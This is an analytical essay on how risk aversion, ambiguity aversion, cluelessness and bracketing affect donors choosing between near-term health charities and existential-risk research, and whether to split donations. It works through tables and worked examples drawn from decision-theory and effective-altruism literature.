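Rethink Priorities tested how attitudes to risk affect the comparison between causes. Laura Duffy's model counts only the next few generations and covers twelve scenarios for a $100 million project on existential risk. The scenarios differ in the chances and sizes of good and bad effects, and she considers three of them implausible.

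She compared these projects with the Against Malaria Foundation, campaigns to free hens from cages, stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter, and reducing ammonia in the shrimp's water. She used both Rethink Priorities' estimates of the animals' capacity for welfare and much lower ones.

Two of her models penalise spending that turns out to make no difference or do harm. A third counts any change in the probability of catastrophe as a difference, whether or not a catastrophe would have happened, and gives extra weight to the less favourable possibilities. A fourth applies risk-weighted expected utility to the state of the world.

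The table gives approximate healthy years of life gained per $1,000 for the charities and five of the projects. The risk-averse figures come from rounded logarithms. A small effect means that success removes 0.5 to 5 basis points of risk per $1 billion, a large effect 5 to 15, and a very large effect 50 to 150.

| Option | No risk aversion | Averse to making no difference (low) | Averse to not lowering the risk (higher) | Averse to bad outcomes (moderate) |
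|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' estimates for hens | 1,130 | 790 | 630 | 1,260 |
| Large effect: 81% chance of helping, 9% of harming | 840 | −16 | 630 | 130 |
| Very large effect: 11% helping, 9% harming | 810 | −500 | −400 | 130 |
| Large effect: 50% helping, 40% harming | 420 | −130 | 160 | 60 |
| Small effect: 81% helping, 9% harming | 190 | 2 | 130 | 25 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 19 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
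| Small effect: 11% helping, 9% harming | 13 | −8 | −13 | 3 |

Without risk aversion, eight of the nine plausible or possible research projects do more good per dollar than the Against Malaria Foundation. With low aversion to making no difference, none do in the model used for the table. With moderate aversion to bad outcomes, six do. Cage-free campaigns match or beat the best of the nine projects under every attitude to risk, but this result depends on the higher estimates for hens. With the lower estimates, the campaigns gain only about 73 healthy years per $1,000 before any adjustment for risk.

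Some of the results are hard to interpret. Duffy writes that aversion to bad outcomes makes research more cost-effective relative to the other causes, as the simple insurance example would suggest, but in her table that aversion lowers the best of the nine projects from 44 times as good as the Against Malaria Foundation to about 6 times. The score of −16 is also doubtful, because a more powerful project with the same odds of helping scores about 400, and her other model of aversion to making no difference gives the −16 project about 100.

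Projects with a substantial chance of doing harm fare badly. If 45% of a project's possible effects are harmful, even a slight aversion to making no difference makes it worse than doing nothing in both models. Duffy may understate the problem, because she assumes that research is always positive in expectation.

Rethink Priorities did not adopt any one of these attitudes. It says it will keep calculating expected values but will also use risk-averse theories to find options that do well under all of them.

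### When survival might be the gamble

L counts as insurance only if the catastrophe is the worst possible outcome. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that for donors who count the far future, a long future full of suffering would be much worse than extinction. He measures value in years of extremely happy human life and considers four possible futures.

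| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

In his model, a donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 and raises the chances of the other three futures in proportion. The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so the donation adds about a billion happy years in expectation.

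With w(p) = p^1.5, the weight on the happy future falls from 10⁻⁵ to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, while the weight on the miserable one rises from 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, so making both futures more likely does more harm than good. On these assumptions, a moderately risk-averse donor should prefer a charity that works towards a peaceful end to humanity over one that tries to prevent extinction. Pettigrew does not endorse this conclusion, and expects many readers to take it as a reason to reject the longtermist's measure of value or the idea that only consequences matter.

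The result depends heavily on the probability assumed for the happy future. If the probabilities of the happy and miserable futures were 10% and 0.1%, still a ratio of a hundred to one, the exponent would have to be about 3, rather than about 1.4, for preventing extinction to look bad. A donor with an exponent of 3 would value a 50% chance of saving 100 lives only as much as saving 12 or 13 lives for certain.

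Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion applies to donors who aren't risk averse themselves. He imagines the leader of a group of eight roped climbers deciding whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Five would accept the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that people choosing for others should give extra weight to the more risk averse among them.

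Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think a simpler explanation of the climbing example is that the leader should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. They add that attitudes to risk are a poor guide when a choice affects who will exist. Suppose a parent can have a child now or a different child later. The first child would face a gamble between a very happy life and a very unhappy one, and would grow up cautious. The second would grow up to love risk but would be certain to have a satisfactory life. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk would favor the other choice.

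They also find that the theory has an odd consequence. Suppose two planets will both become utopias with probability 70% or both dystopias with probability 30%, and w(p) = p². If a utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0, the theory prefers extinction to the gamble on either planet. Yet it rates immediate extinction on one planet at −2, and waiting for a 50% chance to end life on both at −15.5. It therefore recommends ending life on one planet now and giving up the chance to end it on both, even though it prefers extinction to the gamble that the remaining planet then faces.

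Their most practical reply is that hastening extinction is a bad way to prevent a miserable future. Whatever the donor's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the chance of misery by making a good or mediocre future more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. Working against permanent totalitarianism, for example, would also help people now alive. Voluntary extinction is very unlikely, and violent ways of causing extinction could make a miserable future more likely.

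Pettigrew's argument doesn't affect the 824 lives credited to L, because those people are alive now. But the argument gives a donor who also counts the far future a reason to ask whether a research project would only prevent extinction or would also make a miserable future less likely.

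## When no single probability can be defended

The figure of 824 lives for L depends on weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for three values of Δ. A donor might be unable to justify those weights over quite different ones. Such a donor faces ambiguity, and may need a rule other than expected value to choose between L and N.

### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a set of bets that many people choose between in a way no single probability can explain. In the version in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Drawing the winning colour pays $100. People often prefer to bet on the first urn, whether the winning colour is red or black. Preferring it when red wins implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the second urn, and preferring it when black wins implies the same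 about black. Both can't be true, because every ball is red or black and the two chances must add up to 100%.

This preference for known probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion because both bets have the same prizes, and the person dislikes only the unknown odds.

A set of probability functions, instead of a single one, can represent such a state of mind. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) describes a version of this approach by the philosopher James Joyce. A person's definite opinions are whatever all the functions agree on, and the person updates each function separately when evidence arrives.

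A set of probability functions contains more information than the range of values it gives for Δ. Suppose a second research project depends on the same unknown risk as L and always removes twice as much of it. If Δ for L is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, Δ for the second project is between 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. These ranges overlap, so the donor can't rank the projects from the ranges alone. But the second project is better under every function in the set, so the donor can still rank the two using the set.

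### What could justify a set

Models of AI risk conflict, and published estimates of Δ differ by a factor of 100,000. A donor could average the estimates, but people don't agree on the weights or on a prior. In the earlier results on shrinkage, changing only the prior shifted the result from favouring N to favouring L by a factor of thousands.

There is also no track record. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that nobody has good evidence that projects aimed at the far future, including those on AI, achieve their ultimate aims. He doesn't expect such evidence soon, because the effects unfold too slowly to observe. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, add that people know they haven't thought of every relevant possibility, and that any precise probability for the ones they have missed would be arbitrary.

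Ignorance doesn't always call for a wide set, though. Mogensen repeats Joyce's example of someone drawing a coin from an urn where, for every coin biased towards black, another is equally biased towards grey. The person knows nothing about the bias of the coin they drew, yet the chance of grey is exactly 50%. Philosophers have no accepted theory of how wide a set should be given the evidence. A donor who replaces one arbitrary number with a range therefore still has to choose its two ends, and that choice can matter a great deal.

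### Three rules applied to the running example

Suppose the donor can defend only a range for Δ, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, so that L saves between 8 and 8,000 lives in expectation.

The most cautious rule ranks each option by its lowest expected value under any function in the set. *Learning Probabilities* (2019) credits this rule, maxmin expected utility, to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. L's lowest value is 8 and N's is 200, so the donor funds N. Mogensen objects that the rule makes people act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct, which may be allowed but surely isn't required.

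A second rule, α-maximin, gives the highest expected value a weight of α and the lowest a weight of 1 − α. L is better if

α × 8,000 + (1 − α) × 8 > 200

α > 0.024

A donor who gives the best case only 10% of the weight is strongly averse to ambiguity, but still values L at 807 lives. So ambiguity aversion leads a donor to choose N only if it is close to the extreme.

The third rule, maximality, forbids an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every function in the set. Here N is better under some functions and L under others, so the donor may choose either. This doesn't make them equally good. If they were, saving 210 lives instead of 200 would make N better, but under maximality both options would still be permissible.

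The answers depend on the ends of the range. The weight in the table is the share that must go to the best case for L to match N.

| Range for Δ | Expected lives L saves | Worst-case rule | Weight needed | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ | 8 to 8,000 | N | 2.4% | Either |
| −10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | −800 to 8,000 | N | 11% | Either |
| −10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ | −8,000 to 8,000 | N | 51% | Either |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | 8 to 80,000 | N | 0.24% | Either |
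| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 800 to 8,000 | L | None | L |

Allowing for a possible backfire a tenth as large as the best case raises the required weight from 2.4% to about 11%. Raising the top of the range to 10⁻⁵ instead lowers the weight from 2.4% to 0.24%, even if the donor finds so large an effect barely credible. A plain set can't represent that doubt, because a function is either in the set or not. This seems the most serious practical weakness of α-maximin, since the method depends on the ends of the range, which the donor knows least about.

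Maximality has a different problem when there are more than two options. Suppose a third project saves 90 lives for certain, plus half as many as L saves. Either L or N always does better than this project, but which one does depends on Δ. Maximality permits the project because no single option does better for every Δ. A stricter "liberal" rule excludes it, because that rule permits only options that are best under at least one probability function.

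Mogensen uses another of Ellsberg's urns to show that the liberal rule also has a drawback. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function supports both choices, so the liberal rule forbids making both, while maximality allows it.

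### The smooth model

The smooth ambiguity model, by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, uses the whole range instead of only its ends. It gives each possible value of Δ a second-order probability, as the donor did to get 824 lives. But before averaging, it applies a curve that flattens as expected values rise, so that high values count less than proportionally.

With the square root as the curve and the earlier weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, L is worth

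(0.1 × √8,000 + 0.3 × √80 + 0.6 × √0)² ≈ 135 lives

and the donor chooses N. A straight line would give 824 again. The model avoids giving the extremes too much influence, but only for donors who can supply second-order probabilities. Kollin and colleagues say that demanding precise second-order probabilities, while calling precise first-order ones arbitrary, borders on incoherence. That is a fair reply to someone who rejects all precise numbers. Someone who has rough weights and simply dislikes ambiguity can use the model consistently.

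### Ambiguity aversion and the steady programme

In Buchak's comparison of three programmes with equal expected values, risk aversion never puts the steady programme first, but ambiguity aversion does. Suppose the insurance and lottery-ticket programmes each shift the probability by between 0.005 and 0.015, instead of exactly 0.01, and the donor uses α-maximin, with a quarter of the weight on the best case and the rest on the worst. Each of these programmes is then worth 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.75, while the steady programme is still worth 1. Buchak shows that this holds for both existential insurance and lottery tickets, because under α-maximin it makes no difference whether a benefit arrives in good or bad states of the world.

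A donor may be averse to both risk and ambiguity, which have opposite effects on the value of insurance. With w(p) = p² and the same weight on the best case, insurance is worth about 1.5, still more than the steady programme. If the shift in probability could be anything from 0 to 0.02, insurance and the steady programme are worth almost the same.

These figures treat the rest of the world as free of ambiguity. But nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, and research that works best when the danger is greatest may reduce the total ambiguity. Buchak allows for this possibility.

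In the running example, suppose P, the probability of catastrophe, is anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, and L removes one part in 100,000 of that risk. Δ then runs from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, as before. A worst-case donor who looks only at the difference the grant makes compares 8 lives with 200 and chooses N. But for a donor who looks at the state of the world, the worst case is a P of 10%, with 800 million expected deaths. L then prevents 8,000 deaths and N prevents 200, so the same rule leads this donor to choose L.

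The reversal depends on the danger being the unknown factor. If P is known to be 1% and the donor doesn't know whether the research works, L saves 8 lives in the worst case, and N is better from either point of view. If both factors are unknown and the worst case combines a 10% risk with research that removes one part in 10 million of it, L saves 80 lives and N is still better. For AI safety, the effect of the research is at least as uncertain as the danger, so this reply supports L less than it appears to.

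### An experiment with real charities

If ambiguity aversion explained why people give to health programmes, the people who avoid charities like L should be those who dislike Ellsberg's unknown urn. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022) tested this in *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving* with a representative British sample of 1,506 people, and analysed the 1,245 who passed their checks.

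They classed three charities as sure things: the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveDirectly (cash transfers) and the SCI Foundation (deworming). They classed three others as probabilistic: the Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (AI risk). A separate group of 101 people rated the probabilistic charities as less likely to succeed and harder to quantify.

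Participants earned 75 pence by filling in questionnaires. Most then saw one charity of each type, chosen at random, and could give money to one of them or keep it. Later they could give from a second sum to a single charity, also chosen at random.

To measure ambiguity aversion, the experimenters asked people how much they would sell two bets for, one on an urn with five red and five black balls and another on an urn with an unknown mixture. About 34% priced the second bet lower, 47% priced both the same and 19% priced the second higher. To measure risk aversion, they let participants open up to 25 boxes worth 2 pence each, knowing that one held a bomb that would wipe out their winnings. About 84% opened fewer boxes than would maximise their expected winnings.

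When people chose between two charities, 36% gave something, and 85% of those givers picked the charity whose outcome was certain. When they saw only one charity, 36% gave if its outcome was certain and 23% if it was probabilistic. But neither risk aversion nor ambiguity aversion predicted these choices, and unplanned follow-up tests suggested that any effect was negligible. Among people who saw only one charity, those whose past giving seemed purely altruistic, rather than motivated by the good feeling it gave them, were more likely than others to support a probabilistic one.

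People who picked a probabilistic charity also tended to think it had more impact. This could mean that beliefs about impact matter more than attitudes to uncertainty, but the experimenters asked about impact after the choice, so some people may have been justifying their choice. The sums were tiny, and fewer than 50 people chose the probabilistic charity from a pair. Attitudes to an urn worth pennies may also be a poor guide to attitudes to nuclear war. People in this sample clearly preferred sure things, but Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes found no support for ambiguity aversion as the explanation.

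### Choices that lose for sure

Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational people need precise probabilities. In Elga's example, as Mogensen describes it, someone offers two bets in quick succession on an uncertain claim. Bet A pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. Bet B does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a $5 gain, so it seems irrational to refuse both.

Suppose a person can say only that the claim's probability, h, is between 10% and 80%. In dollars,

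Expected value of A = 15 − 25h, between −5 and 12.5

Expected value of B = 25h − 10, between −7.5 and 10

Maximality permits refusing each bet, and so permits passing up a sure $5. Maximizing expected value with any precise h rules this out, because the two expected values add up to $5, so at least one must be positive.

A similar sequence can reduce the number of lives the donor saves. Suppose a donor who has chosen N switches to L, then switches back and pays 5% in fees. Maximality permits both steps, since 200 and 190 are both between 8 and 8,000. But the donor ends up saving 190 lives and could have saved 200 by staying with N.

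One reply is that a series of choices can be irrational even if each choice is permissible on its own. A donor can reject any plan that does worse than another available plan under every function in the set. That rules out refusing both bets and paying to switch back. Mogensen reports another reply, from Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, who argue that the worst-case rule itself avoids Elga's trap. A person who reasons backwards from the second bet sees that if they accept A, they will also accept B and gain a sure $5, while if they refuse A, they will also refuse B.

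Elga's argument also doesn't determine which number to choose. A donor can avoid all these losses by settling on a Δ of either 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁶, but should fund N in the first case and L in the second.

The worst-case rule does badly with some kinds of information. Suppose the donor knows that Δ has exactly a 50% chance of being 10⁻⁷ and is otherwise zero. L saves 400 lives in expectation, and the donor chooses it. A consultant then offers to judge, for free, whether the research works. The donor knows only that the consultant is right between 10% and 90% of the time, for good and bad projects alike.

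Whether the verdict is favourable or unfavourable, the chance that the research works now ranges from 10% to 90%, and the expected number of lives L saves ranges from 80 to 720. The worst-case donor therefore switches to N, which saves 200. Philosophers call this widening of the range dilation. A donor who sees it coming would give up almost half the grant to avoid hearing the verdict, since half of L's original 400 lives is still as many as N saves.

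Mogensen notes that the worst-case rule can require people to pay to avoid free information, while maximality only permits it. Judging whole plans also helps with this problem. Funding L whatever the consultant says saves 400 lives under every function in the set, while funding L only after a favourable verdict saves as few as 140. The donor should therefore ignore the consultant, which is sensible when nobody knows whether the consultant is any good. But this works only if the donor sticks to the plan after hearing the verdict, even though applying the worst-case rule again at that point would favour N.

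### Cluelessness

So far only L has had an uncertain effect. But saving lives changes who is born, how large the population is and how fast economies grow, and these changes continue long after the grant. Mogensen retells a story in which a boy saves the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that such long-run effects leave people who judge actions by all their consequences almost entirely clueless about what to do.

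Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 by distinguishing two kinds of cluelessness. In simple cluelessness, an act could have enormous unforeseen effects, but we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones, so we can treat them as equally likely and let them cancel out. In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. In an abstract listed in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Cluelessness'*, Lok Lam Yim (2019) objects that the distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves thinks.

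Bednets look like a complex case. When fewer children die, parents tend to have fewer children, but studies disagree about whether this fully offsets the lives saved. A larger population may strain the environment, but it may also produce more inventions. Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on each wish it grants to a critically ill child. He argues that a reasonable set of probabilities will include some under which granting wishes does more good in the long run than distributing bednets. Under maximality, a donor who cares only about doing the most good may then choose either charity.

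Mogensen admits he can't prove the set must be that wide, and relies on intuition. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but says he lacks a decision theory that accounts for the long run and its uncertainty and still supports them. He also doubts that work on the far future will turn out to be obligatory, because there is so little evidence that it succeeds.

The direction of N's long-run effects may be as hard to predict as that of L's, but N's effects are probably much smaller. N saves 200 people, or one in 40 million of the world's population. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1%, and N raises or lowers it by one part in 40 million, which changes the probability by 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Among people now alive, that is a gain or loss of two lives, so N still saves between 198 and 202. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, it is a gain or loss of 25,000, far more than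 the 200 lives N saves directly.

L's effects grow too, so a Δ of 10⁻⁹ is worth 100,000 lives, more than N could achieve even if all its side effects were good. If Δ is certainly positive, L is better under every function in the set. But if Δ could be −10⁻⁷, L might cause 10 million deaths, and neither option is better under every function. So the main problem for a donor who counts future people is the sign of L's effect rather than N's side effects.

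### Bracketing

Many people feel that a donor should still prefer funding bednets to granting wishes, whatever happens in the distant future. Kollin and colleagues try to justify this by setting aside, or "bracketing", the consequences the donor is clueless about.

They give an example with three beneficiaries. A donation to the Against Malaria Foundation is worth 10 to a child who would otherwise get malaria, and a donation to Make-A-Wish is worth 1 to a sick child. Future people get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% with Make-A-Wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% with the malaria charity. Including future people, Make-A-Wish has an expected value of 6 and the malaria charity's is between −60 and 15, so neither is clearly better. If the donor sets future people aside, the malaria charity is better, with a value of 10 compared with 1.

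The bottom-up version of bracketing checks each beneficiary separately and ignores everyone for whom the better option is unclear. It can therefore pick an option that produces less in total whatever happens. Suppose option A gives 10 to either Ann or Bob, depending on an event of unknown probability, and 1 to a third person for certain. Option B gives 20 to whichever of Ann and Bob gets nothing from A. B always produces 20 in total and A only 11. But it is unclear which option is better for Ann or for Bob, so the bottom-up version ignores them both and picks A.

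Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a top-down version. It identifies the largest groups of beneficiaries for which one option is clearly better in total, and favors that option if it is the same for all of those groups. This version counts Ann and Bob together, so it favors B. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a pseudonymous essay from August 2026, defended the simpler version (Impartial Partially, 2026). It shared second place among 76 entries in a competition for critiques of cluelessness (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The judges included Mogensen and two of the philosophers who proposed bracketing.

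Both versions of bracketing can rank three options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues answer that a donor who applies bracketing to whole plans won't pay for a series of swaps that leads back to the option they started with. It is also unclear what counts as a beneficiary. Almost any large grant changes who is born, which means many future people would exist under only one of the options. Treating regions of space and time as the beneficiaries avoids this problem, but it is hard to see why a region should matter morally apart from the people in it.

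Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term work over work on the far future. In the running example, whether it does so depends on whether research can backfire. Suppose the donor counts only people now alive and knows in advance which 200 N would save. If Δ is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, L is clearly better for everyone else as a group. But N is clearly better for a group of the 200 and 100 million others, because L would save at most 100 of them in expectation. Because different options are better for the largest groups, top-down bracketing does not rank N against L.

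If Δ could instead be as low as −10⁻⁷, L is not clearly better for any group, while N is still clearly better for the 200, so bracketing favours N. If a donor also counts future people and is sure that Δ is at least 10⁻⁹, L is clearly better in total, so the donor can favour L without setting anything aside.

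## Dividing money between the two as a hedge

A donor who can't decide whether L or N is better may want to give some money to each. If returns are constant, so that each extra dollar does as much good as the last, the expected-value rule doesn't support splitting the money. When L saves 824 lives per $1 million and N saves 200, an even split of $1 million saves 412 + 100 = 512 lives in expectation. Each dollar moved from L to N lowers the total, so under this rule the donor should give everything to L.

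As before, only the average matters, however uncertain it is. If new evidence lowered the 824 to 190, the donor should move the whole grant to N. Every split is equally good at break-even, but otherwise giving the whole grant to the better option beats any split.

An even split guarantees that the donor saves about 100 people, and investors diversify for similar safety. But investors can go bankrupt. Philanthropy has no equivalent, as Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* points out, so a funder can take bigger risks. Coefficient Giving is a large grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its original post on the subject, also called *Worldview Diversification*, says that the organisation aims to be risk neutral, and gives other reasons for dividing money.

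Constant returns are a fair assumption for most individuals. *Counterfactual Giving* compares a median American lawyer's salary of $145,760 with the $557 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2023. Donating the whole salary would raise the total by about one part in four million. Even at a well-known charity, it would add less than a third of a percent. So a typical donor who gives twice as much probably does about twice as much good, except at a small or obscure charity.

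### When returns diminish

A funder with more money may use up the best opportunities. Suppose N still saves 200 lives per $1 million, but $x million given to L saves 2,000 × ln(1 + x) lives. This curve is a new illustration, steeper at the start than the running example. L first saves lives at a rate of 2,000 per $1 million, and after x million the rate is 2,000/(1 + x). The funder should give to L until its rate falls to N's:

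2,000 / (1 + x) = 200

x = 9

A funder with $10 million gives $9 million to L and $1 million to N. If research is only half as good as the funder thought, the condition becomes 1,000/(1 + x) = 200, and L gets $4 million.

| Given to L | Given to N | Lives saved, original estimate | Lives saved, research half as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0 | 4,796 | 2,398 |
| $9 million | $1 million | 4,805 | 2,503 |
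| $6.5 million | $3.5 million | 4,730 | 2,715 |
| $4 million | $6 million | 4,419 | 2,809 |
| $0 | $10 million | 2,000 | 2,000 |

On the original estimate, the best split saves only nine more lives than giving everything to L, because L's last million does nearly as much good as N's first. But a funder who misjudges the research and gives L $9 million when $4 million would be best saves about 300 fewer lives than the best split would.

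A funder who thinks the two estimates are equally likely should give L $6.5 million, the best amount for the average of the two curves. Uncertainty about the research therefore changes the split only by changing the average, as it did when returns were constant. The funder should divide the money because L's returns fall as it receives more money.

A donation of $10,000 is too small to change either rate noticeably. If nobody else has funded L, all of it should go to L. If other donors have already given L $12 million, L's rate has fallen to 154 lives per $1 million, and all $10,000 should go to N. Donors as a group can therefore divide their money even if each small donor chooses a single option.

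What counts as a large funder depends on the field. In the earlier model where each doubling of effort removes a fixed share of the risk, research is still far better than N after the field has spent $1 billion, and another $10 million lowers the return on research by only about 1%. In that case, even a funder with $10 million should give everything to research.

N's returns diminish too, at a large enough scale. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and projects that the 2026 total will approach or exceed $1 billion. To spend that much, GiveWell has lowered its threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark. Coefficient Giving has halved its threshold for health and welfare grants and will now pay $100 to save a year of healthy life, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations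 to $1 Billion* (2026). That is 10,000 healthy years per $1 million, the same as Tarsney's figure for N.

Coefficient Giving wants to bring the two thresholds closer together, because if they differ, someone could do more good by moving money to the side with the higher threshold. It also thinks GiveWell's returns fall more slowly than its own, so a change in its threshold affects its giving to GiveWell's programmes more than its other grants. Similarly, in the example above, N's returns don't fall at all, so N gets whatever money L can't use well.

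### Two charities and risk aversion

Risk aversion can justify a split even when returns are constant. Buchak imagines a donor with $200 and two charities, A and B. Each $100 to a charity does 2 units of good if its approach works and 1 unit if it doesn't. Giving all $200 to one charity therefore does 2 or 4 units of good, while a split can also do 3.

Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of working. Every plan then has an expected value of 3, but a risk-averse donor with w(p) = p² values them differently:

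| Plan | Value to the risk-averse donor |
|---|---|
| All to one charity | 2 + (0.5² × 2) = 2.5 |
| Split, approaches work or fail together | 2 + (0.5² × 2) = 2.5 |
| Split, approaches independent | 2 + 0.75² + 0.25² = 2.625 |
| Split, exactly one approach works | 3 |

Splitting money between two charities helps unless their successes are perfectly correlated, and it helps most if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. Buchak's examples include rival research programmes on Alzheimer's disease or cancer that depend on different theories of the cause.

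The donor may even accept a somewhat worse charity as the second one. If A has a 50% chance of working and the two charities' outcomes are independent, an even split beats giving everything to A as long as B has more than about a 37% chance.

This reasoning doesn't carry over directly to L and N, even though their successes are certainly not perfectly correlated. In Buchak's case, half the money buys half the benefit with the same probability, whereas half the money for L buys half the probability of the same enormous benefit. A risk-averse donor would evaluate these quite differently.

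The slightly risk-averse donor with w(p) = p^1.1, who judges a grant by the difference it makes, values N at 200 lives and L at 165. An even split halves L's probability, which reduces its value by more than half, to 77. The split is therefore worth 100 + 77 = 177, less than N alone. A risk-averse donor who judges a grant by the resulting state of the world instead sees research as insurance, and does best by giving everything to L. Risk aversion can therefore change which option gets the grant, but it gives neither donor a reason to divide it.

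### Probabilities that constrain each other

Hedging because of ambiguity aversion requires a different condition. Suppose the donor can say only that each of Buchak's charities has between a 25% and a 75% chance of working. Giving $200 to A has an expected value of 2 plus twice A's chance of working, which is between 2.5 and 3.5. Splitting the $200 between them has an expected value of 2 plus the sum of the two charities' chances.

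If both chances could be 25% at once, or both 75%, the split's value also ranges from 2.5 to 3.5, so the donor gains nothing by splitting. But if the donor knows that the chances add up to 1, perhaps because exactly one of two scientific models is right and each charity relies on a different one, the split is worth 3 whichever chance is higher. A donor who uses α-maximin with a quarter of the weight on the best case values A alone at 2.75 and so prefers the split.

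Splitting a donation hedges against ambiguity only if a low probability of success for one charity implies a high probability for the other. Choosing charities that work independently doesn't protect a donor who doesn't know the probabilities, because both could be low.

### How well N and L hedge each other

Near-term welfare spending and safety research seem to satisfy this condition in part. Welfare spending does best if the risk of catastrophe is low, because the children it saves then live out their lives, while safety research matters most if the risk is high.

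To test how strong the hedge is, suppose the risk is either 1% or 25%, and the donor can't put a probability on either. L removes one part in a million of whatever risk there is, so it saves 80 or 2,000 lives, assuming the research is ready in time. N's benefit, counted in full lives of 60 years, is 200, but it drops to 158 if the 25% risk falls in exactly ten years, as in the earlier calculation.

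| Share of $1 million given to L | Risk of 1% | Risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 158 |
| 2.1% | 197 | 197 |
| 50% | 140 | 1,079 |
| 100% | 80 | 2,000 |

The hedge here is very lopsided. N loses only 42 lives in the dangerous case, and L gains so much there that $21,000 is enough to make up the loss. A donor who follows the worst-case rule should give that 2.1% of the money to L and the rest to N. Under α-maximin, the donor should give everything to L once the best case gets more than about 6% of the weight, and an even split is not best at any weight.

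The small hedge also depends on the donor counting years of life and on the research working. If the donor counts lives instead, N saves 200 in both cases and the worst-case donor gives L nothing. If the risk might be 25% and the research useless, each dollar given to L makes the worst case worse, and the same donor funds only N. That possibility is hard to rule out, so ambiguity-averse donors are unlikely to find a useful hedge in this pair.

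### When the world or other donors already provide the hedge

Even for Buchak's two charities, the case for splitting assumes that the rest of the world is free of risk. Suppose a disease that would make the world 3 units worse off may be present, and charity A distributes vitamins that work best if it is. Giving everything to A then already insures against the disease. If the disease has a 50% chance of being present and B succeeds independently half the time, a donor with w(p) = p² values giving $200 to A at 1.25, splitting it at 0.875, and giving it all to B at 0.5.

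A second exception comes from Tarsney's work on background uncertainty. If the donor is uncertain enough about how much value the world contains, giving everything to the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominates splitting, so even a risk-averse donor has no reason to split.

Other donors may favor one of the two. If they give at least $200 more to A than to B, a risk-averse donor with $200 should give it all to B, because that does most to balance the total. A donor who cares about the total should therefore find out where others are giving before dividing their own money.

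Large funders do something similar with timing. Coefficient Giving expects other funders to bring much more money in later years, so it is spending more now to keep the combined total smoother over time (*We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving*, 2026). It concedes that the later money may never arrive.

Whether this matters to a donor depends on whose giving they want to hedge. A donor who wants their own money to make a difference will ignore what others have done. If they instead see giving as a joint effort, they should ask how to divide everyone's money, and at that scale diminishing returns already require a split.

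### Dividing money between moral outlooks

Another argument for splitting the money is based on disagreement about values. Coefficient Giving currently divides its money between four of what it calls worldviews, which are sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. One prioritises measurable gains in health and income, another the prevention of global catastrophes, and a third scientific and technological progress. The fourth extends concern to animals.

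Coefficient Giving's main reason for dividing its money is moral incommensurability. Two outlooks that differ on whose welfare counts may have no shared scale for comparing a year of a child's life with a slightly safer future. The organisation therefore funds each outlook according to how credible it seems overall. It accepts that this doesn't maximise good by any single standard, and that many philosophers would dispute the premise.

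In the running example, suppose Δ is only 10⁻⁹, so that $1 million for L saves 8 people now alive, and a donor gives 1% credence to an outlook that also counts 10¹⁴ future lives. On that outlook, L saves 100,000 lives. If the donor averages across outlooks, L is worth about 1,000 lives and gets the whole grant. If the donor instead divides the money by credence, L gets $10,000 and N gets $990,000, because each outlook's share depends on its credence rather than its stakes.

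However, dividing money between outlooks doesn't always divide it between L and N. If Δ is 1.03 × 10⁻⁷, L saves more people now alive than N does, so both outlooks would fund L. Dividing money between outlooks also isn't a hedge in the sense used so far, because a good result for one outlook doesn't make up for a loss to the other.

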